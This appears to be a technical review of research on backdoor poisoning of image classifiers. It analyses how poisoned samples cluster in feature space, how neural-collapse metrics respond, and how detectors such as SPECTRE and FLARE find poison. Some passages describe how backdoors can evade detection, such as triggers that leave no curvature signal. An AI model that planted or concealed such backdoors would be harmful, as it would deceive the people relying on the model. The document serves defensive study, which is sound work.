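Under BadNets, $I(X;T)$ for the poisoned samples rises sharply early in training, and a distinct poisoned cluster appears in the t-SNE plot at the same time. The timing matches the early drop in loss that Li and colleagues observed for this attack. The cluster stays separate from the clean target images for the rest of training and later divides into subclusters. After compression, the poisoned samples still have a higher $I(X;T)$ than the clean classes.

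Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a small patch leaves nearly all of the original picture intact. The network first learns the patch, which draws the poisoned images together, and then encodes the frogs and lorries behind the patch. Chen and colleagues gave much the same explanation for their poisoned MNIST digits.

The subclusters fit this account, and they may also explain the extra information even if the trigger plays no special role. The poisoned samples come from ten classes, whereas the clean aeroplanes come from one. Ten equally large and fully distinct subclusters would add $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, of information. Colouring the points by original class would show whether the subclusters correspond to classes such as frogs and lorries, and counting the subclusters would show how much of the extra information they explain.

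### Blend: a compact cluster that never joins the class

Blend samples also form a cluster early, but it is small and compact and stays separate from the target class throughout training. $I(X;T)$ for these samples starts low and falls almost to zero. The 5,000 samples therefore end up with practically the same features, even though the images under the noise come from ten classes.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the overlay, which covers the whole image and weakens its original content. The network discards the remaining content and keeps the trigger, so the poisoned samples collapse to a point of their own. In the notation of the covariance decomposition, the spread of the poisoned group, $S_{\text{poison}}$, becomes too small to distinguish from noise while the gap persists.

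One measurement in the paper supports the separation without relying on a plot. To validate their estimator, Liu and colleagues estimated how much information the network's output probabilities contain about whether an image carries the Blend trigger. They got 0.3025 nats out of a possible 0.3251. The training label alone would give 0.194 nats, because poisoned images and clean aeroplanes share the same label. The probabilities therefore distinguish most of the poisoned images from the clean aeroplanes. Since the network computes its output from the last hidden layer, the features there must carry at least as much information about the trigger. This is the closest the study comes to measuring separation, but it does not give the distance between the groups.

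The information curves also suggest that the poisoned images and the clean aeroplanes are apart. At convergence, $I(X;T)$ for the whole target class is about the same as for a clean class, even though more than half of the target class contributes almost nothing through $I_{\text{poison}}$. If the clean aeroplanes carry about as much information as images of other classes do, $I(B;T)$ has to make up the difference, which requires the two groups to be apart.

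### WaNet: separation late in training

WaNet's warp moves pixels slightly and adds nothing to the picture, so almost all the original content remains and the trigger is hard to pick out. In the early plots, the poisoned samples lie among the clean ones and keep many features of their original classes. They separate only in the compression and convergence phases, and they form a looser cluster than Blend's. The poisoned samples' $I(X;T)$ follows that of the clean samples at first, then declines moderately and ends above Blend's.

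The backdoor may start working well before this late separation. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured attack success during the first ten epochs of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, also with 10% poisoning. With a single target label, WaNet's success rate rapidly approached 100%. If the noisy network behaves similarly, triggered images reach the target region well before the poisoned training samples form a visible group. The loss formula allows that order, but nobody has yet shown it within a single run. The two networks differ, and noise may slow the learning of a faint trigger.

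### Label-consistent poison, and a conflicting result

Label-consistent samples take the opposite course. Liu and colleagues found that they were scattered among the clean clusters early in training and gradually merged into the target class. The images are all correctly labelled as aeroplanes, but adversarial noise makes them hard to recognise, which could explain the early scattering. Their shared label and remaining aeroplane content then draw them towards the other aeroplanes.

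The paper's account of this case is inconsistent. In one passage, $I(X;T)$ is lower for poisoned samples than for clean ones because the network relies on the corner pattern and discards the original content. In another, merging raises $I(X;T)$ for the same poisoned samples because their features now include content from several classes. The first account suggests a tight group held together by the trigger, like the Blend cluster, and is hard to reconcile with a merger.

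Qi and colleagues also obtained a different picture at the end of training. They measured separation directly in the feature space with the silhouette score. For each image in the target class, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other images in its own group, clean or poisoned, and $b$ its mean distance to the images in the other group. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over the class. They trained ResNet-20 networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, without injected noise and with 150 poisoned images per attack. BadNets scored 0.474, the label-consistent attack 0.396 and Blend 0.261. A score of 0.474 means, roughly, that images in the other group are 1.9 times as far away as images in the same group. For Blend the factor is about 1.35. So the attack whose samples merged in one study was well separated in the other, while Blend, which formed the most detached cluster in the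 noisy network, had the lowest score of the six standard attacks that Qi and colleagues compared.

The poisoned images in the label-consistent attack were also separated well enough to detect. SPECTRE, a detector that refines Spectral Signatures with a more robust estimate of the clean images' covariance, removed all 150 of them. It also removed 96.4% of the Blend images, so even the lowest of these separation scores reflects a real difference in the features.

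Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. The poison share was about 3% in Qi and colleagues' networks, compared with 25% for the label-consistent attack and 53% for Blend in the noisy network. With 150 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, the average silhouette score mostly reflects the clean images, so a wide spread among them lowers the score even if the poisoned group is compact. Data augmentation may also matter. Qi and colleagues normally used random flips and crops, and they note that one source-specific attack known for mixing poisoned and clean features still shows a notable separation when training includes augmentation. Liu and colleagues used no augmentation. Noise can also hide an otherwise measurable gap.

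In "FLARE", Activation Clustering found 99.5% of the BadNets samples, 90.4% of the WaNet samples and none of the label-consistent ones. The label-consistent result can't be taken as evidence of a merger, because the target class probably had no clean images for the poisoned ones to merge with or separate from. Hou and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 10% for every attack, and for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that means all 5,000 images in the target class. Their accuracy figures suggest that they did poison the whole class. After their own method had removed every poisoned image, a retrained network reached 84.6% accuracy on clean test images, compared with about 94% for a clean network. That is roughly the accuracy one would expect from a network that had never seen one of the ten classes.

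Activation Clustering also detected none of the Blend samples. In this case the target class did contain clean images, but about half of its images were poisoned, and the method's size test is unreliable at that proportion.

### Less poison, other images and another network

Liu and colleagues repeated the measurements with 1% poisoning for the label-changing attacks and 10% of the target class for the label-consistent one, reporting information curves but no plots of the features. $I(X;T)$ for the whole target class became nearly indistinguishable from that of the clean classes under every attack. For Blend and WaNet, $I(X;T)$ for the poisoned samples fell quickly to almost zero. For BadNets and the label-consistent attack, $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ was much lower than at the higher poisoning rate.

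The first of these results does not establish a merger, because at a 1% rate the curve for the whole class would approach that of a clean class even if the poisoned cluster remained fully intact. The poison share is about 9% at that rate, so the separation term $I(B;T)$ can add at most 0.31 nats to the class total, less than half its maximum at the 10% rate. The poisoned samples' own information also has a weight of only 9%. For WaNet, the near-zero value suggests that the loose cluster becomes tight when poison is scarce, but it does not show where that cluster lies. A fine-tuning experiment discussed later found that features can be tangled at 1% poisoning.

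The curves for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, resembled those for CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues took 4,000 images per digit to keep the classes balanced and left the other settings almost unchanged. Halving the noise to 0.2 on CIFAR-10 raised all the information values but left the patterns the same.

VGG16, an older convolutional network, differed from the ResNet-18 in two ways. Under BadNets, the poisoned samples' $I(X;T)$ was closer to that of the clean samples than in the ResNet-18, which Liu and colleagues interpret as weaker separation of the trigger from the image content. The curves do not establish this, because two groups can carry equal amounts of information and still lie far apart. Under Blend and WaNet, $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ stayed higher than expected, and Liu and colleagues suggest that VGG16 continues to use the original content behind the trigger. If so,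 the Blend overlay leaves enough of the image for one network to use and another to ignore, and the course of the cluster would depend on the architecture as well as on the attack.

### The stealth score and "seamless" integration

The abstract describes BadNets as integrating "more seamlessly" into the model than many attacks that people cannot see. This is puzzling because the plots show the BadNets samples in a separate cluster from early in training until the end. The claim is based on a stealth score, where lower values mean greater stealth.

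To calculate it, Liu and colleagues choose epochs from the four phases. At each one, they take the information value for the target class and subtract the average for the clean classes, ignoring the sign. They do this for the clean target images, the poisoned ones and the whole class, after rescaling the values to a common range. The averages for $I(X;T)$ and $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ form a representation term and a prediction term, and the score is the mean of the two. On CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning rate, the scores compare with the t-SNE plots as follows:

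| Attack | Representation term | Prediction term | Stealth score | Poisoned samples late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.390 | 0.174 | 0.282 | Separate, with subclusters |
| WaNet | 0.326 | 0.473 | 0.400 | Separate, loosely grouped |
| Blend | 0.392 | 0.496 | 0.444 | Separate and compact |
| Label-consistent | 0.593 | 0.463 | 0.528 | Merged into the target class |

The label-consistent attack has the worst score of the four, although it is the only one whose poisoned samples merge with the target class. BadNets has the best score and a persistent cluster. The score compares amounts of information, regardless of where the poisoned samples are. Poisoned samples at any distance from the clean images would score zero if their two amounts matched those of the clean images.

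BadNets's low score also comes entirely from the prediction term. Its representation term is almost the same as Blend's and higher than WaNet's. Liu and colleagues use $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ as a proxy for the network's confidence, but the two are only loosely related. If a network gave every poisoned image the same near-certain prediction, its output would hardly vary, and the mutual information would be close to zero. A large value means the output varies from image to image in a way the features account for. "Seamless" can therefore mean only that the outputs for BadNets samples vary about as much as those for clean images.

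BadNets also did not always have the lowest score. At the lower poisoning rate, it scored 0.480 and the label-consistent attack scored 0.465. On SVHN, the scores were 0.532 and 0.493. But among the label-changing attacks, BadNets had the lowest score in all three comparisons.

### Noise, t-SNE and the missing gap

The injected noise makes $I(X;T)$ measurable, but it also changes the network. In the MNIST experiments of Goldfeld and colleagues, the number of validation errors stayed at about 50 for noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, then rose to 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. With little noise, the networks' features also resembled those of a noise-free network, but the resemblance weakened as the noise grew. A standard deviation of 0.4 looks high on this scale, but the comparison is imperfect because the MNIST networks used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, while the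 activations in a ResNet can grow until the noise is comparatively small.

Goldfeld and colleagues also found that, at high noise levels, features can cluster without any fall in information, because the noise has already blurred the differences that clustering would remove. In a small network with ReLU units, the kind that ResNets use, they saw almost no compression. A falling curve is therefore reasonable evidence that samples have drawn together, but they may also have done so when the curve is flat.

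The noise in the features also limits what the experiment can reveal about neural collapse, because it keeps the spread within a class above zero however long training lasts. It is also uncertain how well the network had fitted its data. Liu and colleagues give a test accuracy above 90% when they describe the architecture, but one of their validation checks uses an observed accuracy of 80%. If the lower figure refers to the training images, the network was far from the 99.9% at which Papyan and colleagues start the terminal phase. In that case, the persistent BadNets and Blend clusters may belong to a stage before the pressure to merge is strongest.

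The evidence for how the four clusters develop comes mainly from t-SNE plots, which have the weaknesses described earlier and can also hide noise. Bergam and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every squared distance in a dataset leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. With a standard deviation of 0.4 in each of the 512 features of a ResNet-18, it adds about 164 to the squared distance between any two images. If two perfectly tight groups lie 10 units apart before the noise is added, images in the same group end up about 12.8 units apart and images in different groups about 16.2. The silhouette score is then only 0.21, but a t-SNE plot could still show two clearly separate groups.

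The order of events is more reliable than the distances because it depends only on which samples are neighbours. The contrast between BadNets and WaNet at the start of training is therefore probably real. The study includes no measurement of how the BadNets gap changed after the cluster formed, so it is unknown whether the gap grew, held steady or shrank. Recording the silhouette score and the distance between the two means at every epoch would track the relative and absolute gaps, respectively.

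### Separation in other layers

All of these observations concern the last hidden layer. Hou and colleagues used t-SNE to plot 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning, at shallow, middle and deep layers of trained ResNet-18 networks. They found no layer in which poisoned and clean samples separated consistently. When BadNets images were relabeled as the next class, the two groups were distinct in the sixth and tenth layers, but the separation faded in deeper ones. When BadNets images were given a random wrong label, the groups were distinct in shallow and middle layers. WaNet with next-class labels produced no evident separation in most layers.

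Unlike these attacks, the ones that Liu and colleagues followed give every poisoned image the same target label. With one target, the trigger alone determines the answer, and the network can ignore the rest of the picture. Under the next-class rule, the network has to recognise a frog in order to label a frog with a patch "horse". It must retain the original content until it has combined it with the trigger. After that, the poisoned frogs and the clean horses need the same output, so one would expect their separation to fade with depth. The results of Hou and colleagues are therefore compatible with a persistent BadNets cluster in the single-target case, where Activation Clustering, which examines only the last hidden layer, found nearly all the poison in their own networks.

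Their detector, also called FLARE, records how far the most extreme activation in each feature map of every layer departs from that map's usual range. It then drops the deepest layers one at a time until clean images from different classes form a single group. A clustering algorithm splits the dataset in two, and FLARE flags as poisoned the group that stays intact over the wider range of densities. For WaNet with the next-class rule, FLARE found 95.8% of the poisoned samples, with no false alarms, and Activation Clustering found none of them.

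FLARE also found 92.1% of the poisoned samples from Adaptive-Patch and wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean images. Adaptive-Patch is one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress separation in the last hidden layer. So poisoned samples can blend into the target class in that layer and still be distinguishable earlier in the network. The same may be true of the label-consistent samples that merged in Liu and colleagues' plots, which cover only the last hidden layer.

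## Neural collapse measured in poisoned and clean networks

The noise in Liu and colleagues' networks kept the classes from shrinking to points. The paper that introduced ETF-FT, which removes backdoors by fine-tuning, trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks on clean and poisoned data and tracked all four regularities of neural collapse past the epoch when the training error reached zero.

In a fully collapsed network, every class is a point, and all the points are equally far from the centre and from one another. The ETF-FT paper hypothesises that a backdoor works partly by deforming this symmetric arrangement, especially in the weights of the last layer. If so, a poisoned network should collapse more slowly or less completely than a clean one.

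### How much of the target class was poison

The team used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Their trigger was a small solid patch. They added the patch to each image outside the target class with a fixed probability, and moved the patched images into the target class. They report this probability as the poisoning rate, so the rate is slightly higher than the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned.

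On CIFAR-100, poisoned images make up half the target class at a poisoning rate of 1%, and at 5% the class contains about 2,475 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. GTSRB's classes vary in size, so the table's shares assume a target class of average size. In most of these networks, clean images are a minority of the target class.

| Network | Poison share | NC1 | Unevenness of weight lengths | NC3 | NC4 |
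|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, clean | 0 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.142 | 0 |
| GTSRB, 5% | 68% | 1.35 | 0.217 | 0.175 | 0.017 |
| GTSRB, 10% | 81% | 2.25 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.069 |
| GTSRB, 20% | 89% | 5.06 | 0.280 | 0.238 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0 | 0.892 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 50% | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 83% | 0.883 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |

All the measures are zero under perfect collapse. The unevenness column, part of NC2, shows the standard deviation of the classifier's weight-vector lengths divided by their mean. NC4 is the fraction of training images that the network assigns to a class other than the one with the nearest mean, averaged over classes.

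### Three datasets, three results

The GTSRB results fit the hypothesis well. NC1 is 32 times as high at 20% poisoning as in the clean network, and NC3 and NC4 rise with every increase in the poisoning rate.

On CIFAR-10, the team saw no significant difference in NC1 or NC4, which fell to zero in both clean and poisoned networks. The networks differed in NC2 and NC3. As the poisoning rate rose, the lengths of the class means became less even, and the lengths of the weight vectors much less so. The target class caused both effects because its mean and weight vector were consistently shorter than those of the other classes.

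NC1 and NC4 barely changed on CIFAR-100, although the paper's text says that they were noticeably weaker there too. NC1 is 3% higher than in the clean network at 1% poisoning and 1% lower at 5%. NC4 reaches 0.0001, which is about five images in 50,000. The larger changes were in the unevenness of the weight lengths, which grew sixfold, and in NC3, which rose by almost half.

The team also say that clean networks always collapse at least as far as poisoned ones on every measure. Four entries in their full table contradict this, each by 1% or less. The table has no estimate of how much the values vary between training runs, so these differences may be due to chance, and so may the 3% rise.

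The conclusion that backdoors are incompatible with neural collapse seems too strong, because variability collapse still occurred on CIFAR-10 when the training set contained poisoned samples.

### A transpose where a pseudo-inverse should be

The ETF-FT team's definition of NC1 reads

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\top}\big),$$

with a transpose where Papyan and colleagues have a pseudo-inverse. $\Sigma_B$ is symmetric, so transposing it does nothing. Taken literally, the formula multiplies the spread within classes by the spread between them instead of dividing one by the other.

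Using the product affects any comparison between networks because, unlike the pseudo-inverse version, it depends on the scale of the features. Doubling the length of every feature vector would make the product 16 times as large, and features 2.4 times as long would be enough to explain the whole rise on GTSRB from 0.157 to 5.06. The product also increases when classes move further apart, even though that isn't weaker collapse.

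It is probably a slip of notation. The team took their metrics from earlier work, where the pseudo-inverse is standard. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) uses it because it is popular, while noting that it is awkward for theory, and *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) has the same formula, including the factor in front. NC4 also gives some reassurance, because rescaling all the features does not change which class mean is nearest to an image. The rise in NC4 on GTSRB must therefore reflect some change in the geometry, not just in scale.

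Even with the pseudo-inverse, NC1 values from different networks are not always comparable. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, point out that the measure becomes unstable when the class means barely differ in some direction, because the pseudo-inverse magnifies any spread in that direction. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the 999th eigenvalue of $\Sigma_B$ was about 0.002, far below the typical value. Software discards eigenvalues below a chosen threshold, so NC1 can also depend on that choice.

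GTSRB's 43 class means differ in at most 42 directions. Suppose that NC1 is 0.157, and that the variance within classes is the same in all 42 directions, as is the variance between classes. If the variance between classes then fell a thousandfold in just one direction, NC1 would rise to 3.9, even though no image had moved relative to its class mean. Two classes of similar signs with nearly identical means could have roughly this effect.

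### Disruption outside the target class

The NC4 values on GTSRB put a lower limit on the number of classes disrupted. Each class has the same weight in the average, so a single class can contribute at most 1/43, or 0.023. The value at 5% poisoning, 0.017, could therefore come from the target class alone. At 10% poisoning at least three classes must be involved, and at 20% at least eight.

On GTSRB, the weight lengths are also too uneven for a shortened target class to be the whole explanation. If the target's weight vector shrank to zero and the other 42 kept the unevenness they had in the clean network, the measure would reach only 0.239, less than the 0.258 and 0.280 found at the two higher rates.

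It is unclear why poison in one class would disturb so many others. The size of the target class may be one cause, since at 20% poisoning a target class of average size grows to nearly 12 times the average size of the rest. But size can't be the only cause. At 5% poisoning, the target class on CIFAR-100 is about six times as large as the others and NC1 doesn't rise, whereas on GTSRB it is only about three times as large and NC1 rises almost ninefold. GTSRB is uneven to begin with, and the class means of its clean network vary five times as much in length as those of the clean CIFAR-100 network.

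Slower training may also explain why poisoned networks look less collapsed when training stops. The team report that the metrics of poisoned networks generally fall more slowly than those of clean networks and end higher. The poisoned networks might have caught up with more training.

### How much a poisoned cluster could add to NC1

A poisoned cluster that survives inside the target class adds to the variance of that class, so it could explain the high NC1 on GTSRB. The covariance decomposition makes it possible to check whether the added variance is large enough to do so.

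Suppose the class means form the ideal symmetric arrangement, each at distance $R$ from the overall mean. $\Sigma_B$ is then $R^2/(C-1)$ in each of the $C-1$ directions in which the means differ, and its pseudo-inverse multiplies by $(C-1)/R^2$. The gap contributes $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$ to the covariance of the target class, and the target class makes up $1/C$ of $\Sigma_W$. Write $d_\parallel$ for the part of $d$ that lies in those $C-1$ directions. The gap then adds

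$$\Delta\mathrm{NC1} = p(1-p)\,\frac{C-1}{C^2}\,\frac{\|d_\parallel\|^2}{R^2} .$$

If the poisoned and clean groups were as far apart as a class mean is from the centre ($\|d_\parallel\| = R$), which is a very large gap, this would add 0.005 to NC1 on GTSRB at 5% poisoning and 0.002 at 20%. NC1 actually rose by 1.19 and 4.90. To produce those increases by itself, the gap would have to be more than 15 times $R$ at 5% poisoning and about 48 times $R$ at 20%, which is hardly credible for two groups that share a label.

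A gap of constant length would also give the wrong trend. Once poison makes up most of the class, adding more lowers $p(1-p)$, so the gap should add less to NC1 at 20% than at 5%. Any other extra spread inside the target class, such as subclusters among the poisoned images, also has a weight of only 1/43 in the average.

These figures are rough because GTSRB's class means are not perfectly symmetric, but the mismatch is a factor of hundreds. Most of the rise must come from wider spread in many classes, or from class means moving closer together in some directions. A poisoned cluster may well have survived in these networks, but the NC1 values are not evidence that it did.

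On CIFAR-100 the problem is the opposite, because the same large gap would change NC1 too little to detect. It would add 0.0025 at 1% poisoning and 0.0014 at 5%, while the measured values differ from the clean network's value by 0.025 and −0.009. These numbers therefore can't show whether the poisoned and clean images are far apart or completely merged.

CIFAR-10, with ten classes, is the only case in which NC1 places some limit on the distance between the two groups. At 10% poisoning, the same gap would keep NC1 at 0.022 or above. If NC1 in a poisoned network fell to 0.001, $\|d_\parallel\|$ could be no more than about a fifth of $R$. The team reports that NC1 goes to zero, which suggests that the two groups move closer together, at least in the directions that distinguish the classes.

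### The other 503 directions

NC1 doesn't measure any part of the gap that is perpendicular to the differences between class means. With ten classes in a ResNet-18, it leaves out 503 of the 512 feature dimensions.

Xu and Liu show that the loss does little to close such a gap. If half of a class's features shift along a direction orthogonal to all the classifier's weight vectors, and the other half shift the opposite way by the same amount, the class mean and the loss stay the same, while the variance within the class can grow without limit. The same holds if one part of the class is poisoned and the other clean, provided that their shifts cancel out in the class mean. Proofs that full collapse is the only minimum rule this out by penalizing the length of the features.

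Real networks spread out in this way. Xu and Liu split the within-class variance of a ResNet-50 into two parts during training on ImageNet. The part in the directions of the class means fell steadily, while the part outside them kept growing. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that the distance between two halves of a class also grew. Relative to the distance between classes, it rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. Its rank correlation with NC1 was about −0.9 on three datasets but only −0.21 on the fourth.

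A measure that counts every direction would be better to report alongside NC1. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) uses the trace of $\Sigma_W$ divided by the trace of $\Sigma_B$, which includes the other 503 directions and needs no pseudo-inverse. This ratio still averages over classes, so a poisoned cluster would barely show up in it on CIFAR-100.

Xu and Liu propose a different replacement, the Variability Collapse Index:

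$$\mathrm{VCI} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\Sigma_B)}{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)}, \qquad \Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B .$$

The index is more stable and does not change under invertible linear transformations of the features. It was designed to reflect how well a linear model can predict the class labels from the features, which makes it a poor tool for finding poison. If each class is a single point except for a gap perpendicular to all the differences between class means, the labels are still perfectly predictable, so the index is zero, the value that indicates complete collapse.

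### Does the short target class point to a gap?

The shorter target mean on CIFAR-10 might be a trace of a gap that NC1 misses. Measure all positions from the overall mean, as NC2 does. The mean $m$ of the target class then satisfies

$$\|m\|^2 = (1-p)\,\|m_{\text{clean}}\|^2 + p\,\|m_{\text{poison}}\|^2 - p(1-p)\,\|d\|^2 .$$

If the clean and poisoned groups are each at the usual distance $R$ from the centre but in different places, their average is closer to the centre than either group, and this holds in all 512 dimensions. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, a target-class mean 10% closer to the centre than the other class means would correspond to a gap of 0.87$R$ between the two groups. The groups could therefore be far apart even when the target-class mean is only modestly closer to the centre.

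The CIFAR-100 figures show why this inference is risky. If the target class alone accounts for the extra unevenness in the lengths of the class means, and its mean became shorter as on CIFAR-10, then it was about 18% shorter than the rest at 1% poisoning and 32% shorter at 5%. By the formula, a 32% reduction requires a gap of 1.95$R$ between the poisoned and clean images. Two groups at distance $R$ from the centre can be at most 2$R$ apart, so these would be on almost opposite sides of it, and a linear classifier could hardly give both the same label with confidence. Something else must have shortened the mean, perhaps the number of images in the class. A clean network with an equally oversized class of ordinary images would show how much of the effect comes from size.

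### Measuring the gap itself

The total variance of the target class would be more informative than an average over all classes, but it would still be ambiguous. Suppose half the class is poisoned and its total variance is $0.25R^2$. The class could be one diffuse cloud in which poisoned and clean images are thoroughly mixed. It could equally be two perfect points at a distance $R$ from each other. The decomposition separates these cases through the fraction of the variance that the gap accounts for:

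$$f = \frac{p(1-p)\,\|d\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{target}}} .$$

For the mixed cloud $f$ is 0, and for the two points it is 1.

A useful experiment would record $f$ and $\|d\|/R$ at every epoch, from the start of training until well into the terminal phase. If $\|d\|/R$ falls towards zero, the poisoned images are merging with the class. If it levels off while $f$ climbs towards 1, the two groups are collapsing to separate points. If $\|d\|/R$ falls while $f$ rises, the cluster would be getting easier to detect as it merges.

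It would help to split $d$ into the part that contributes to NC1 and the part that doesn't, since only the first must go to zero when NC1 does. Randomly splitting a clean class in the same proportions would give a baseline, because the means of two random groups also differ. This can be done with existing kinds of networks and attacks, using the features of the target class at each checkpoint and a list of the images that carry the patch. Anyone who poisons their own training data has that list.

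## How close triggered images come to the target-class mean

NC1 averages over a whole dataset, so it can miss the distance between poisoned images and the clean images of the target class. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) measures a similar distance, from the mean feature of each CIFAR-10 class, with and without the trigger, to the clean target-class mean. The measurements accompany a theory of hard-to-detect backdoors in which neural collapse moves the poisoned samples to the target-class mean.

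### From neural collapse to near clones

Granziol argues that neural collapse brings poisoned samples to the target-class mean, whatever they originally showed, because they have the target label, and that a new image with the trigger is a near clone of them in feature space. For a simplified model, Granziol proves that the attack can work on near clones while a warning sign defenders look for disappears.

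Neural collapse mainly affects training images, so new triggered images may not come close to the target-class mean. Hui and colleagues also found that test features are more spread out when the training set is smaller, so the features of new triggered images might be rather spread out if the network learned the backdoor from a few hundred poisoned images. Even the poisoned training images may not come close to the mean, since poisoned GTSRB networks collapsed less as the poisoning rate rose.

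*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) explains why a backdoor should affect the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which serves as the warning sign. A trigger $\delta$ changes an image slightly but changes the loss a lot. If the loss is flat to first order at the clean image, the second-order term must account for all of the change $\Delta L$, so the curvature along the trigger is about $2\Delta L/\|\delta\|^2$. Halving the trigger's length quadruples the curvature needed for the same change in loss. In logistic regression on MNIST, poisoning greatly increased the largest curvature with respect to the input but barely increased the largest with respect to the weights.

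### A kernel model of the poisoned group

Granziol uses kernel ridge regression, which scores a new input $x$ by its similarity to every training input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x, x_i).$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity, and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ come from fitting the $n$ training labels with a penalty of strength $\lambda$. Suppose that $m$ of the training inputs are poisoned, with target label $y_t$, and that they are so alike that every pair has the same similarity $k_0$. They then act as a single point $\zeta$. If the clean samples have no influence there, each poisoned sample gets the same coefficient $a$, which satisfies $(n\lambda + k_0 m)\,a = y_t$. At a triggered input $x_0$, the poisoned group changes the score by

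$$\Delta f = k(x_0,\zeta)\;\frac{m}{n\lambda + k_0 m}\;y_t .$$

With few poisoned samples, the effect grows in proportion to their number. With many, it levels off.

For a squared loss, the main contribution to the curvature is a spike in one direction, equal to the squared slope of $f$. With a Gaussian kernel, $k = e^{-r^2/2\tau^2}$, where $r$ is the distance from $x_0$ to $\zeta$ and $\tau$ sets how quickly similarity fades, the spike is

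$$\frac{r^2}{\tau^4}\,(\Delta f)^2 .$$

At a fixed distance $r$, the curvature grows with the square of the attack's effect. But as $r$ shrinks toward zero, the curvature goes to zero while the effect approaches its maximum, because a Gaussian is flat at its peak.

| Distance from the poisoned group | Effect on the score, share of maximum | Curvature spike, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 61% | 100% |
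| $0.5\tau$ | 88% | 53% |
| $0.1\tau$ | 99.5% | 2.7% |
| $0.01\tau$ | almost 100% | 0.03% |

The lay summary of *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* calls this range a "twilight zone", where the attack works but the warning sign is too weak to detect.

The formula omits a second curvature term, proportional to the error $f-y$. With a Gaussian kernel, this term is the same in every direction at $\zeta$, so it creates no spike. A more serious limitation is that the result covers only the curvature at the triggered image. The score must still change between a clean image and its triggered copy, and a smaller trigger requires a steeper change. A defender who examined inputs between the two could find a steep slope even if the loss were flat at the triggered image.

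In Granziol's own networks, the direction of greatest curvature also partly matched the trigger pattern. Their overlap was 0.50 on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, where 1 is perfect alignment and a random direction would score close to zero. The feature distances also come from 1% poisoning, though possibly from different networks.

### Near the poisoned group, or near the clean class?

The relevant distance in the model is between a triggered input and the poisoned group. Granziol extends the kernel to deep networks by replacing inputs with their features, so $r$ becomes a distance in feature space, but the formula still does not include the clean target images. A triggered image can be a near clone of the poisoned samples whether those samples have merged with the clean class or form a tight cluster far from it. The curvature spike vanishes in both cases.

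The formula for the attack's effect, however, is more consistent with the poisoned images forming a separate cluster. If 450 poisoned images had merged completely with 5,000 clean target images, all 5,450 would contribute equally to a triggered image's score, and the poisoned ones would supply only 8% of it. The derivation leaves out the clean images, which is reasonable only if they are dissimilar to the poisoned ones.

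Kernel regression also can't explain how the poisoned images became alike. A frog and a lorry with the same small mark in one corner differ about as much in pixels as they did without it, so the network has to learn features that bring them together. Kernel regression describes very wide networks whose features stay essentially fixed during training. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* compares two such kernels on Gaussian data, one for a shallow network at initialisation and one for the same network trained with a small learning rate. The kernel for the trained network gives features that are no more collapsed than those of the untrained one. A kernel that adapts to the data gives lower NC1, but does not always follow the trend in real networks. The theory therefore relies on neural collapse to justify assuming a tight group, but derives the consequences from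 a model that does not reproduce neural collapse.

A calculation with fixed features is also a poor guide to what a trained network does with a trigger, because it can give the wrong attack strength. Seddik and Seddik compared a linear classifier with a model that has one extra feature aligned with the trigger, using data that matched the statistics of MNIST threes and eights. With 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the linear classifier and 97% against the model with the extra feature. Granziol's nonlinear kernel is more flexible than a linear classifier, so this gap does not carry over to it directly.

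### Feature distances on CIFAR-10

The feature measurements come from a trained network and do not depend on the kernel model. The target class is aeroplanes (class 0). The default trigger in Granziol's code is an L of three white pixels near the top right corner. At a setting of 1%, the code adds this trigger to about 450 images from the other nine classes and relabels them as aeroplanes, which gives a poison share of about 8%.

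All values below refer to penultimate features. A group's spread is the root-mean-square distance of its images from their mean, so the squared spread is the group's total variance.

| Class | Clean mean to clean target mean | Triggered mean to clean target mean | Clean spread | Triggered spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, aeroplanes (target) | 0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1, cars | 5.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
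| 2, birds | 5.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 3, cats | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 4, deer | 5.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 5, dogs | 5.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6, frogs | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7, horses | 5.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 8, ships | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 9, lorries | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

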